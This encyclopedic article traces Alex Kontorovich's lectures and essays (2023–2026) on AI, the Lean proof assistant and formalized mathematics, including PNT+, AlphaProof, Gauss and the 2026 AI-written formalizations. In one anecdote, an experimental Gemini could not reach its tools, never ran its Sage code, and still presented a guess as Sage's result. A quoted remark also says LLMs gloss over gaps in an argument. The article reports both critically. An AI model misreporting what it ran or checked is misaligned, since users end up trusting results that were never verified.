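# Alex Kontorovich's talks and interviews on AI and the future of mathematics

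## From number theory to Lean, and the 2023 lecture on AI assistance

Alex Kontorovich is a number theorist at Rutgers University. Since 2023 he has lectured and written about how artificial intelligence and computer-checked proof will affect mathematical research, starting with a talk at a US National Academies workshop in June of that year. A long essay followed in autumn 2025, then a live panel in July 2026 and a published conversation in October 2026. AI improved so fast over those three years that several of his predictions have already been tested.

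Kontorovich was born in Russia and came to the United States at eight, speaking no English. Mathematics was the only school subject in which he was ahead. His *Biographical Sketch* (2023) lists a first degree from Princeton, a doctorate from Columbia in 2007, and posts at Brown, Stony Brook and Yale before Rutgers. He has sat on the scientific board of *Quanta Magazine* since 2017, and his videos with popular YouTube channels have drawn more than 100 million views. He and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, run the PNT+ project, a public effort to write the prime number theorem and related results in a form that a computer can check. He also advises the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, the checking software that the project uses. He disclosed that role, which is relevant to his argument that mathematics needs such software, in his 2025 essay.

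Kontorovich cared about certainty before he became interested in Lean. In a January 2020 podcast with Strogatz, *Alex Kontorovich on the Absolute Truth of Pure Math*, he said that a proof in his field must hold "beyond any doubt whatsoever for any human being for the rest of time". He also called proof a kind of "antiauthority", because anyone can work through it from basic principles instead of taking an expert's word.

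Analytic number theory, which uses the tools of calculus to study whole numbers, makes that standard hard to meet. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) describes proofs that run to scores of pages. Each is a chain of smaller results (lemmas) that hold only while certain parameters stay within certain ranges, and all the ranges have to be compatible in the end. One wrong minus sign can invalidate the proof of the main theorem. He could check a messy piece of algebra once with a program such as Mathematica and never return to it. He wanted a program that could do the same for the logic of a whole paper.

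He came across a candidate while teaching complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. The slides of his 2024 talk, *Polymath-type Projects in the age of Formalized Mathematics*, date this to September 2000, evidently a mistake for 2020, since the 2025 essay puts his start about five years earlier. The software was a long way from being useful to him. Even in 2025 he could not formally *state* most of the theorems he cared about, let alone prove them. So he came to want enough computer-readable mathematics to do research with, and then enough AI to produce it.

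### Language models and proof assistants

A large language model (LLM) is a function that takes in a context, a possibly very long sequence of words and punctuation marks, and gives a probability for each item that might come next. Kontorovich illustrates this with a Harry Potter sentence that breaks off at the bottom of a page, just before it says what Harry doesn't know how to do. The next word might be "destroy" with a probability of 20%, "find" with 7%, and "sandwich" with 0.003% (the figures are made up). A chatbot is a program built on top of the model. It runs the function, picks one word, adds it to the context, and repeats until it picks a signal to stop. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same question can produce different answers.

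A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, leaves nothing to chance. It is software that checks each step of a proof, written in a formal language, down to the axioms. Such programs go back to the late 1960s. Lean is one of the newest, and Leonardo de Moura first developed it at Microsoft Research to certify that computer code has no bugs. It works for mathematics too because one can write a proof as a program and a theorem as the specification which that program has to meet. A very small example:

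```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The brackets introduce two natural numbers, *a* and *b*, and the claim after them is that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. The second line is the proof, which cites by name a theorem already in Lean's library. Lean accepts it and displays "No goals", meaning that nothing remains to prove. If someone changes the claim to *a* + *b* = *b* + *b*, the same proof produces an error. Lean does not check whether the claim is the one its author had in mind, so a person still has to read it.

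Lean users share Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that people have written and maintain, so that they don't have to build every proof up from the axioms. In June 2023, the mathematician Adam Topaz put it at over a million lines. Eighteen months later, in *What formalized mathematics is all about*, Topaz (2024) put it at over 1.5 million, but added that it was not yet at the level of research mathematics.

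Formalization means rewriting ordinary mathematics in a language that a proof assistant can check, and it is slow for reasons outsiders may not expect. In an example from the 2024 slides, a lecturer on complex analysis can say "piecewise differentiable curve" without elaborating, but someone defining the term in Lean has to decide whether the points where the pieces join form a finite set, an arbitrary set or a sequence, and whether the curve must be smooth at the ends of each piece. A poor choice makes the definition awkward to use in every later proof.

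### Four Holy Grails

Kontorovich spoke on June 14, 2023, the last day of the workshop "AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning". He wrote up the lecture in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (Kontorovich 2023), and the organizers summarized the spoken version in their proceedings, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023). Both make the same argument, but some of the best-known illustrations are only in the notes.

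Kontorovich worked backwards from the possible end goals of the enterprise. He called each one a "Holy Grail" and started with the most ambitious.

Kontorovich imagined an AI solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, which he meant to stand for any famous open problem. The AI might produce a million lines that nobody can follow, and people like him would then spend their lives trying to work out what the proof meant, though he conceded in a footnote that some other AI might explain it. Or the proof might be clear and beautiful. He was not sure that this was better, because he would be "out of business", writing prompts when he would rather be enjoying a hard problem.

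**AI makes "alien math".** In this scenario, AI invents its own definitions, conjectures and theorems faster than people can follow. Kontorovich granted that AI had already helped find patterns, such as the "murmurations" that researchers noticed in 2022 in data about elliptic curves, which are central to number theory. He was not very impressed, because humans had written the programs that generated the data and the AI part was statistics, much as Gauss had guessed the prime number theorem from tables of primes. Inventing a new kind of structure would go beyond finding patterns in data.

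A mathematician has an idea for a theorem, breaks it into propositions and then lemmas, tries standard and non-standard techniques on each, searches the literature, revises the statement and starts again. Much of this felt to Kontorovich like work a mathematician could hand over. In the laboratory sciences, a senior researcher directs a team of students who work on smaller problems in parallel. Mathematicians don't work that way, for many reasons, but AI might let them.

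In Kontorovich's more precise version of AI assistance, a mathematician asks an LLM about a lemma in ordinary language. The LLM goes back and forth with Lean, then replies in ordinary language with what it was able to prove and attaches a formal certificate that the argument is valid.

He expected the AI assistant in the medium term, but called solving the Riemann hypothesis and making alien math "distant science fiction". His view on the Riemann hypothesis was an impression, and he gave no argument or date for it. Tao made a bolder prediction the same month, June 2023. *AI in math reasoning conference* (2023), a thread Lars Ericson started on the Lean community's chat server, quotes a new essay in which Tao expected that AI of about 2026, used properly, "will be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research".

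### Three conjectures

Most of the lecture was about how to develop the AI assistant. Kontorovich presented his view as three "conjectures", a half-joking label because they are about technology rather than numbers.

Kontorovich's first claim is that LLMs which learn from natural language alone "will not reason reliably at the level of professional mathematics". His reason is that a proof must be exact, while ordinary language can be approximate. If an LLM writes a Bach chorale that is 98% believable, everyone is delighted. A proof that is 98% correct may be worthless, because the missing 2% may be false or may hide a problem as hard as the original one. He wrote that producing and editing are separate activities, even in the human brain. LLMs are good at producing, but mathematics needs an exact editor. According to the National Academies, he gave another reason in the spoken lecture: nearly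 everyone learns to talk without instruction, while advanced mathematics takes years of training.

The chorale comparison proves less than it seems to, because human first drafts also contain errors, and experts often repair them. Tao wrote in his essay that even the nonsense produced by the LLMs of 2023 often mentioned relevant concepts, and that an expert could, with effort, turn a failed idea into a correct and original argument. So a 98% correct proof, though worthless as a proof, may still be a very useful suggestion. The conjecture is also hard to refute as stated, because "reliably" is not quantified and "alone" seems to exclude any model that has also learned from computer code or formal proofs.

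Kontorovich raised the main objection himself. OpenAI, Google and others were working to prove him wrong, and they had far more resources than he did and people he called much smarter than himself. They were betting that with enough data and large enough models, LLMs would learn to solve professional problems, as they had already learned to pass many standardized tests.

His reply did not depend on winning that bet. Even if an LLM wrote something that read like a perfect paper, mathematicians would still need to know whether it was right, and they would have to referee thousands or millions of such papers to separate the sound ones from the "hallucinations". He therefore conjectured next that the path to AI that helps research mathematicians runs "through an adversarial process, likely involving Interactive Theorem Provers", in which one program proposes and another tries to find fault. This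 is the stronger half of his case, because better LLMs produce more papers without making any one of them certain. In 2025 he added a calculation of how small errors compound over a long proof.

The remaining conjecture concerns data. The chatbots of 2023 had needed trillions of data points to work as well as they did, while all the formal libraries together contained perhaps 10 million. Kontorovich was deliberately loose about the unit (bytes, lines of code, or pairs consisting of a goal and the next line of proof), but the choice hardly matters for his purpose because the gap is a factor of at least 100,000. He therefore described "producing orders of magnitude more lines of formalized professional-level mathematics" as the "current rate-limiting step".

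### Why formalization had to come first

Kontorovich saw some reason to hope that the libraries would grow. Formalizers were catching up with new research. They formalized the 2017 solution of the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics, after two years, and a 2021 counterexample to a conjecture of Kaplansky in algebra after one. They formalized Thomas Bloom's theorem on sums of unit fractions before the journal's referees had reported. The state of the art had also advanced from a difficult theorem about simple objects, the primes, in 2004 to difficult theorems about very complicated objects by 2022. He admitted that he had chosen his examples selectively and that most research was still hard to formalize.

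The last encouraging sign came from his work with the mathematician Heather Macbeth. They had formalized a fact from topology that a first-year doctoral student should be able to prove, and nearly every line of the Lean version matched a line of the proof a human would write.

He countered with the claim that "humans alone will never reach a trillion lines of formalized mathematics", which he called Theorem 4. He wrote that the proof is obvious, and a rough calculation supports it. If a skilled person wrote 100 lines every working day, or about 25,000 a year, a trillion lines would take 40 million years of labor. So AI would have to do the formalizing, and it should become good at formalizing known mathematics before anyone asks it to solve new problems. AI and human formalizers would then help each other progress until the libraries were large enough to train a dependable research assistant.

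Kontorovich credited the idea of autoformalization, which is formalization done by AI, to a 2020 paper by Christian Szegedy, then at Google. He had heard Szegedy make the case for it in *AI for Mathematics* (2023), a February talk to the Lean seminar that Kontorovich helped run at Rutgers. The seminar's project that spring was a small attempt to address the data problem. According to DIMACS's *Rutgers LEAN (Mathematics) Seminar* (2023), participants were formalizing many different proofs of the Pythagorean theorem, partly to provide more examples for autoformalization.

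The argument depends much less on Theorem 4 than on the assumption that an AI needs anything like a trillion lines. Kontorovich noticed this weakness, and a footnote added in print mentions a new result in which a model learned to write code impressively well from billions of tokens (the units of text that a model reads), not trillions. He answered that any method able to produce a billion lines of formal mathematics could probably produce a trillion. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how many lines an AI needs.

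Topaz, who spoke in the same session, described how AI could help without such a stockpile. People who formalize a long proof first sketch it, marking each unproved step with the placeholder "sorry". An AI could try to fill each placeholder, saving people work whenever it succeeded. They would fill the remaining gaps themselves, as they would have done anyway. On this view even a weak AI is useful immediately, because Lean rejects incorrect proofs. Topaz and Kontorovich agreed on Lean's role as a checker but differed over how much had to happen before AI could start to help.

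In the proceedings' account of the discussion, nobody challenged the three conjectures. Most of the questions came from the moderator, Brendan Hassett of Brown University. Asked how mathematicians could earn credit for work on a shared library, Kontorovich proposed a journal of formal mathematics, in which a paper would accompany each major contribution and give hiring and promotion committees something familiar to judge. Hassett also asked whether AI could support breakthroughs that join distant fields. Kontorovich was more optimistic than in his notes on alien math, and thought it could because statistical models are so good at finding patterns.

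### The prime number theorem as a trial

In May 2024 Kontorovich told an online number theory seminar about the PNT+ project, which had opened to volunteers on January 31 of that year. His slides are about people working together and don't cover AI. They show how much people could formalize when working at full capacity.

The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to *x* is close to *x*/log *x* when *x* is large. Others had formalized it, first in 2005, but in other proof assistants. Lean needed its own version as a step towards formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof relies on more general results of the same family. Kontorovich said that every few weeks he posted a list of tasks that were ready to take on. Volunteers claimed them, so that no two people did the same work, and sent in their proofs. "All I have to check is that statement is correct", one slide reads,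 because Lean checked the proofs. The proof was complete on April 8, after 68 days.

He compared a big theorem to a rocket bound for Mars. Nobody would get far if each engineer had to make every part alone, yet mathematicians are supposed to understand nearly everything they use. In practice they trust their co-authors, and he thought that many errors come from this. With Lean, they could use a result like an off-the-shelf component, because its specification is exact and the software guarantees that it meets it. In 2020 he had told Strogatz that he wanted to know things for himself, from basic principles, and although he still wanted certainty, he was now willing to rely on software for it.

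The volunteers also had to work around large gaps in Mathlib. It lacked much of an undergraduate course in complex analysis, including the theorem that a closed curve has an inside and an outside. That theorem is notoriously tedious to formalize; one proof takes 10,000 lines of code, according to the slides. The team used rectangles instead of general curves. Mathlib already had a theorem which implies that a well-behaved function integrates to zero around a rectangle, and a large rectangle divides neatly into smaller ones. The team could therefore close in on the single point where the function is not well-behaved without defining the inside of a curve in general.

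A stronger form of the prime number theorem, which uses a more exact estimate and bounds its error, had not yet been proved in Lean. Kontorovich's slides set a modest version of it as the next goal, with an error smaller than *x* by a factor of exp(*c*(log *x*)^(1/10)) for some constant *c*, where the classical result has 1/2 in place of 1/10. Lichtman and Han (2025) presented a Lean proof of the strong form in *Gauss* in September 2025. They had obtained it with an AI agent, also called Gauss, and it completed a challenge that Kontorovich and Tao had set in January 2024.

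## 2025: why accurate AI would still need formal proof

Kontorovich finished his essay *The Shape of Math To Come* in September 2025 and posted it in October. He was more willing than in 2023 to believe that LLMs might get very far with natural language alone. He argued that mathematicians would need formal proof even if they did, and he proposed a way to produce enough of it.

Kontorovich first used the essay's title for a lecture at the Technion in Israel on March 4, 2024, with an abstract promising "ongoing experiments at the interface of human and computer mathematics". Six weeks later he gave a lecture at Wesleyan University with the same title and abstract (Kontorovich, 2024, *Annual Coven-Wood Lecture Series*). Both talks came too early to include most of the AI results that the essay relies on. IPAM's *Congratulations ICM Invited Speakers* (2025) listed him in July 2025 as a plenary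 lecturer at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. The following May, the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026) reported that he would speak there about autoformalization, which is closer to the essay's subject. Neither announcement mentions the essay.

In January 2025 he had also joined Robert Ghrist of the University of Pennsylvania for a recorded Zoom event about practical ways to use language models in mathematical research. AMR's *Practical AI for the working mathematician* (2025) described it as a conversation between the two. Two days later, Kontorovich (2025) called it an "interview with Rob Ghrist" in *LLMs for (Informal) Math*, so Ghrist evidently answered the questions.

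### How small errors add up

In 2023 Kontorovich had said that a proof which is 98% correct may be worthless. In the essay he did the arithmetic. Suppose that an LLM gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time, that the argument has 1,000 steps, and that success at one step has no bearing on success at another. The chance that the whole argument is right is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

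Kontorovich compares this to multiplying 437 by 82 on paper. An adult hardly has to think about each step (2 × 7 is 14, write the 4, carry the 1), but a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

The result depends heavily on the error rate. With 99.99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right is about 90%. Kontorovich writes that even such a system would be unreliable over thousands of steps, and over 10,000 steps the chance does fall to 37%. But an LLM that makes a tenth as many errors can complete an argument ten times as long with the same chance of success.

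The 0.004% figure also assumes that nobody catches and corrects errors along the way. If a checker finds 99 of every 100 wrong steps and the LLM corrects them, the remaining error rate is 0.01% per step, and the chance of success rises to about 90%. An LLM working with Lean could retry each step that Lean rejected, and at 99% accuracy it would need about 1,010 attempts on average to complete 1,000 steps.

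Kontorovich doubted that compounding errors would hold AI back for long. He wrote that in 2023 no AI system could earn a single point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, one point short of gold. Several systems claimed gold-medal scores in 2025, and about half of them worked purely in natural language. He conceded that formal verification was not strictly necessary for hard problems, at least at that level.

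He expected the trend to continue. In a loose analogy with chess ratings, he rated elite high school mathematics at 2300, a new doctorate at 2500 and the giants of the field above 2800, and he asked why AI should not eventually pass 2800 too. He also forecast that by the summer of 2026 the number of leading AI systems competing in the Olympiad might return to zero, because commercial developers would find it too easy to bother with, though open-source models might still take part.

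### A hundred papers a day

In his main argument, Kontorovich imagines an AI that already does original research and writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are entirely correct and one contains an error. He would not rely on it, because he wouldn't know which paper was wrong. He would have to check all 100, and checking a paper at the frontier of research may be nearly as hard as writing it. He could look through the papers for ideas, but he couldn't build on their theorems.

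He would much rather have an AI that wrote ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof, than the other machine, which would write 3,650 times as many. He would want this only if he had learned to read formal statements well enough to confirm that they mean what he intends.

Kontorovich himself raised the objection that human papers contain errors too, so 99% accuracy might already be better than the published literature. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of formalization, has a similar view of the literature. The announcement of his 2025 Simons Foundation lecture, *Where is Mathematics Going?*, describes existing mathematical knowledge as mostly correct but with "plenty of errors (some serious)".

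Kontorovich replied that readers judge a human paper by how clear the exposition is, whether the author uses techniques in the standard way, and how well the author handles awkward special cases. He also quoted a private message in which Buzzard said he felt far less motivated to read an AI's paper properly. A human author believes the paper is true, while an LLM will gloss over any gap in the argument to reach the result it has announced. If 100 equally polished papers arrived every day from the same source, the usual signs would not help readers find the bad one.

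This explains why an AI's errors could be harder to find than a colleague's. It doesn't justify Kontorovich's further claim that any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable, even at 99.999% accuracy. At that rate the imagined AI would produce one flawed paper every 2.7 years, and mathematicians already rely on a literature that is surely worse. His argument is stronger when papers build on each other. If a theorem depends on 100 papers, each with a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%. Experts gradually find the mistakes in important human-written papers by using them, but they could not do that for 36,500 new papers a year.

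### Helping Mathlib catch up

Mathlib, which had roughly 2 million lines in 2025, was still too small for most researchers to work in Lean. Kontorovich supposed that new mathematics grows exponentially at a rate δ and formal libraries at a rate ε, and said that δ is larger "as far as I can tell." The share of mathematics available in Lean then shrinks in proportion to e^(−(δ−ε)*t*), where *t* is time, even though Mathlib keeps growing. If AI made the two rates equal, the share would stop falling, but the library would catch up only if ε exceeded δ.

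He measured neither rate. Mathematicians also need only the literature that their own field builds on, so Lean could become usable in some fields long before it caught up overall. Other experts agree that the gap is a serious obstacle. Degenne says in *Can We Accelerate Formal Mathematics with AI?* that large parts of research mathematics are still out of Lean's reach because nobody has formalized the prerequisites.

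Kontorovich's solution was quasi-autoformalization, in which several AI agents formalize known mathematics and a person steps in wherever that saves time. He didn't need the system to be fully automatic, since he wanted to use it for research and was happy to help it. He illustrated it with the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational from a standard textbook by Walter Rudin. Suppose √2 = *m*/*n*, where the whole numbers *m* and *n* are not both even. Then *m*² = 2*n*², so *m*² is even, and therefore *m* is even. That makes *m*² divisible by 4, so *n*² is even, and *n* is too, which contradicts the choice of *m* and *n*.

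An agent called the Decomposer breaks this argument into steps small enough to formalize. Rudin doesn't explain why one can choose *m* and *n* so that they are not both even, or why a whole number that is not of the form 2*k* must be of the form 2*k* + 1. Kontorovich had the LLM Claude act as the Decomposer, and it divided the argument into 11 small lemmas.

The Translator then writes each lemma in Lean, with "sorry" in place of a proof. One line of the result was:

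```
have lemma5 : ∀ k : ℤ, Even (k^2) → Even k := by sorry
```

This states that for every integer *k*, if *k*² is even then *k* is even. The Solver has to replace "sorry" with a proof, in this case by assuming that *k* is odd and showing that *k*² would be odd too.

When the Solver fails, the Conductor finds the cause. It can then get smaller steps from the Decomposer, get a better statement from the Translator, or search Mathlib for an existing proof. The finished proof that √2 is irrational took 140 lines and some help from Kontorovich. A search of Mathlib would have found the theorem `irrational_sqrt_two`, which reduces the proof to a single citation.

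### AlphaProof and the zeta function

Kontorovich first drew this scheme in May 2025, while on sabbatical at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He was having lunch there with Thomas Hubert, a leader of DeepMind's AlphaProof project, and Sanjeev Arora and Chi Jin, two leaders of an open-source rival. The day before, he and Hubert had tried AlphaProof as a Solver on unfinished tasks from the PNT+ project.

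One task concerned the Riemann zeta function, ζ(*s*), which number theorists use to study the primes. Its absolute value grows without limit as the complex number *s* approaches 1. Mathlib already contained a precise version of this fact, and Kontorovich needed a simple consequence of it, that ζ(*s*) has absolute value at least 1 whenever *s* is close enough to 1 but not equal to it. A mathematician would call this immediate, but proving it in Lean can take a long argument about limits. According to Kontorovich, AlphaProof had trained only on Olympiad problems, which never involve limits or complex analysis.

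AlphaProof found a proof that Lean accepted, although even an expert formalizer could barely follow it. Kontorovich didn't mind, because he already knew why the statement was true and could move on to the next task. He was also not writing for Mathlib at this stage. In the slides of a 2025 workshop talk, he said he hoped the PNT+ work would eventually be good enough for the library but that it was not yet.

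To Kontorovich's surprise, AlphaProof also disproved "embarrassingly many" of the statements he had written for the trial. It searches for a proof and a disproof of every statement at the same time. DeepMind built it that way because Olympiad problems often ask for an answer, such as the set of all integers with some property. An LLM suggests about 100 possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly refutes around 98 of them and concentrates on the rest. On PNT+, the same feature exposed Kontorovich's errors in translation. He could usually see at once which assumption he had left out, so he would add it and try again.

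He gave no count of successes and failures, so the trial doesn't show how often AlphaProof would succeed on such tasks. It is evidence against his 2023 view that a shortage of formal mathematics was holding AI back, because AlphaProof had improved largely by practicing on problems by itself and could prove a lemma in a field new to it. By January 2026 he was using it routinely enough to have a copy set up on his own computer. In a chat log from the project, Monticone, Tao and Kontorovich (2026) were assigning tasks to volunteers. Kontorovich claimed one and reported 19 minutes later that AlphaProof had solved it.

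Gauss, the agent that completed the strong prime number theorem, did more of the work by itself. In Kontorovich's terms, it was both Translator and Solver, and the mathematician Jared Lichtman was the Decomposer. In an online discussion that September (Poiroux, Topaz et al., 2025), Auguste Poiroux, speaking for the team, said that "human supervision" of Gauss had meant that people wrote the plan of the proof in ordinary mathematical language and refined it whenever the agent struggled. Another participant asked how the team made sure that the Lean definitions and theorems matched that plan.

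### Correct proofs of wrong statements

Lean cannot settle that question. Kontorovich used the Archimedean property to show how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The property is a basic fact about numbers: for every positive number ε, there is a natural number *N* such that 1/*N* is less than ε.

In Lean every function must give a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. This lets users apply rules such as (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *a*/*c* + *b*/*c* without first proving that *c* is not zero. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so anyone who writes the Archimedean property as "for every ε > 0 there is a natural number *N* with 1/*N* < ε" can prove it by choosing *N* = 0, since 1/0 = 0 < ε. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that a large enough *N* works. The statement should have required *N* to be positive.

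AlphaProof's search for disproofs would not catch this mistake, because the faulty statement is true.

The same convention could have affected the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function in a certain strip of the complex plane lie on one line. The function is undefined at *s* = 1, which is in the strip but off the line, yet Lean has to assign it a value there. If that value had been 0, it would have made the usual statement of the hypothesis false in Lean. Kontorovich imagined an AI announcing that it had disproved the Riemann hypothesis in a gigantic, unreadable proof that depended only on this assigned value. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who formalized the function for Mathlib, worked out the value and found that it is not 0.

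Christian Szegedy, who led the team behind Gauss, told Kontorovich that it doesn't matter if formal statements and definitions are wrong, and asked him, "Don't you believe in mathematics?" He argued that mathematicians have always got things slightly wrong at first and corrected them later. They first defined open sets for intervals on the number line, then for any space with a notion of distance, and finally without distance at all. The Poincaré conjecture also changed after its first statement. Szegedy expected errors in formal mathematics to be corrected in the same way. If a wrong statement is useful, the people who use it will discover the error, and if nobody uses it, it does no harm.

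The Archimedean example supports his point. Suppose someone uses the faulty version to prove that the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … tends to 0. They will need to know that 1/*n* is at most 1/*N* whenever *n* is at least *N*. This fails when *N* = 0, so they will have to correct the faulty version.

Szegedy concluded that mathematicians do not need to learn Lean. Kontorovich could not accept this, because he felt personally responsible for any formal statement of his, whether he or a machine had translated it. He told a story he had heard from visitors from DeepMind. Mathematicians had asked an experimental version of Gemini, Google's LLM, for the genus of a curve (roughly, the number of holes in the corresponding surface). Gemini wrote correct code for the algebra program Sage and reported that the answer was one. The mathematicians knew it was two and wondered whether they had found a bug in Sage.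 But someone had accidentally left on a safety setting that cut Gemini off from outside tools, so it had never run the code and had presented a guess as Sage's result.

The story is a good reason to distrust an AI's report that it has checked something, but a mathematician can deal with that by running Lean on the finished proof. Szegedy was talking about statements that Lean accepts even though they formalize the wrong claim. A better reply to him is that use exposes an error in a statement only when someone builds on it, and people care about some theorems for their own sake. Buzzard had the same worry, and told Ornes (2026), in *The Great Disruption*, that AI-written code may not represent the theorem a mathematician thought they were proving, even when Lean accepts it. Kontorovich acknowledged that the choice between his caution and Szegedy's optimism might be a matter of temperament.

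### When mathematicians would switch

Kontorovich expected most mathematicians to take up Lean once it saved them time. To measure this he defined the formalization factor:

(time to discover and formalize a result) ÷ (time to discover it and write it up in the ordinary way).

An older measure, the de Bruijn factor, is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the ordinary proof, and people commonly put it between 4 and 10. Kontorovich thought that length no longer mattered much, because an LLM can write thousands of lines very quickly.

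His model was LaTeX, the software mathematicians use to typeset their papers. Before LaTeX, they gave handwritten pages to a secretary and waited weeks or months for a typescript. Donald Knuth released the underlying program, TeX, in 1978, but for years it was too awkward for most people. Around 1990, by Kontorovich's estimate, working in LaTeX became faster than working by hand, and soon nearly everyone had switched voluntarily. They also found that it helped them think, because they could rearrange a half-finished argument and see what was missing.

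He put the formalization factor in 2025 at perhaps 10 or 100, depending on the field and on how well the mathematician knew Lean. For it to fall below 1, Lean would have to become easier to install and use, AI would have to do the tedious work, and mathematicians would have to benefit from checking during their research, not long afterwards. Above all, Mathlib would have to be large enough, which he thought it could be within 5 to 10 years for many core areas, with sustained help from AI. This would take well-organized, reusable code as well as correct proofs, a task he later called canonization.

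A factor below 1 is hard to reach. Discovery time counts on both sides of the ratio, so unless Lean speeds up discovery, as Kontorovich hoped it would, formalizing a result has to take less time than writing the paper. LaTeX had an advantage over Lean in that an author could typeset a formula from any branch of mathematics without waiting for others to build a library.

He thought that students might switch sooner than their teachers. He wrote that teaching proofs only in words is like teaching chess by reading out the moves without showing the board. Lean displays the current assumptions and the remaining goal after every line, so beginners don't have to keep them in their heads. He was trying this in an undergraduate course on real analysis, which he taught as a kind of video game. He also saw a risk that mathematicians would split into those who used formal languages and those who didn't,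 and that these languages would hide the ideas behind a proof.

The essay ends with a forecast from 2000 by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who expected a golden age of collaboration between mathematicians and computers but warned that it might be brief. Afterwards, people might only operate theorem-proving machines and look for uses for the results. Kontorovich was more hopeful. He recalled the finite field Kakeya conjecture, on which leading experts had made slow progress for years before Zeev Dvir proved it in 2008 with elementary methods. He thought many open problems might be just as approachable, and that AI could find the right combination of known techniques where no human had had the stamina to try them all. He expected the genuinely hard problems to outlast this period, and fully expected the Riemann hypothesis to "remain formidable even for sophisticated AI systems".

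## 2026: AI-written proofs and the panel at the mathematicians' congress

Kontorovich's 2025 plan, quasi-autoformalization, relied on a person to help AI agents when they got stuck. Within months the agents needed much less help. By the summer of 2026 they were writing Lean code faster than anyone could turn it into something other mathematicians could use.

### Formal proofs in bulk

Sphere packing is the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska's work on it in 8 and 24 dimensions earned her a Fields Medal in 2022. Hariharan, now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, was formalizing that work with several colleagues when Math Inc, the company that develops Gauss, contacted them. He told Scientific American that the company shared formal proofs of some smaller parts of the project in the fall of 2025, and "then the communication stopped."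 Poiroux said Math Inc had too few people to improve Gauss and work on Hariharan's project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. By early March 2026 the company had announced a complete formalization, about 200,000 lines long.

This angered many people who work on Mathlib. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis explains that Math Inc had taken the credit for being first, which left little reward for anyone who cleaned up the code. He quotes Patrick Massot, an expert on formalization, who predicted that AI companies would turn the field into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to pick less shiny projects.

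A larger formalization came out of a new theorem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C*, so the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. According to notes on Reservoir, a registry of Lean packages, the model's construction achieves *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ greater than 0. For any *C*, *C*/log log *n* eventually drops below δ, so the number of pairs exceeds Erdős's bound.

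The construction uses an infinite tower of number systems from class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory that dates from the early 20th century. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* describes the result as a known technique applied to a problem where experts had not thought to use it. Most of these experts had expected the best known arrangement of points to be essentially optimal.

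Kevin Buzzard described the formalization in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. In under a week, the company Logical Intelligence had proved in Lean that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of class field theory. That theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove, and in 2025 Buzzard had considered formalizing the general theory a fantasy. On June 26 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided the company's new model, Sol, to a proof that assumed nothing beyond the axioms. Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, compared with the 2.3 million lines Mathlib had accumulated in nine years.

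Most of those lines formalized already known mathematics. Asher (2026) reports in *Formalize everything, now!* that a version that assumed two results of class field theory needed only about 33,000 lines, less than 3% as many.

By October a mathematician outside the AI companies could work at a similar pace. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes formalizing a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. A year earlier, Kontorovich had put the formalization factor at 10 or 100. For the 145-page paper it was barely above 1, because 36 hours is very little next to the time it takes to discover and write up that much mathematics. It was not below 1 because the formalization started from a finished paper, which added to the work of ordinary writing.

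### Canonization

In 2023 Kontorovich had called the shortage of formal mathematics the rate-limiting step. By 2026 there was plenty of formal mathematics, but little that anyone could build on. Kontorovich uses "canonization" for the missing work of turning a one-off formalization into library mathematics that is "general, reusable, coherent, efficient, and compatible with the rest". Bessis quotes this definition from Kontorovich's account of learning formalization, and it has since reached software engineers through posts such as Laughing Meme's *Canonization and the Overhang*. Kontorovich called the work "extremely difficult and time-consuming" because it often changes the definitions, the way other proofs use them, and sometimes even the theorem.

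In the PNT+ project, for example, a theorem about integrals around rectangles was enough for the prime number theorem, but someone with a different problem may need circles or arbitrary curves. To canonize the result, someone would have to choose a definition of a curve that suits all these uses, prove the theorem for it, and rewrite the earlier proofs to fit. The work continues after the code enters Mathlib. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, who help to run the library, describe in *Growing Mathlib* (2025) redesigning parts of it to compile faster, phasing out old definitions without breaking the proofs that use them, and sorting new contributions without overloading the reviewers.

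Bessis compares this with ordinary software, which a company can release and repair when users complain. Nobody uses a Lean proof until a later proof imports it, perhaps years later. In the spring of 2026 he judged that the best models' ability to canonize "barely exceed[s] zero", and he expected formal mathematics to split into two layers: Mathlib, which people can understand, and "Mathslop", a store of results known to be true through proofs that nobody has understood.

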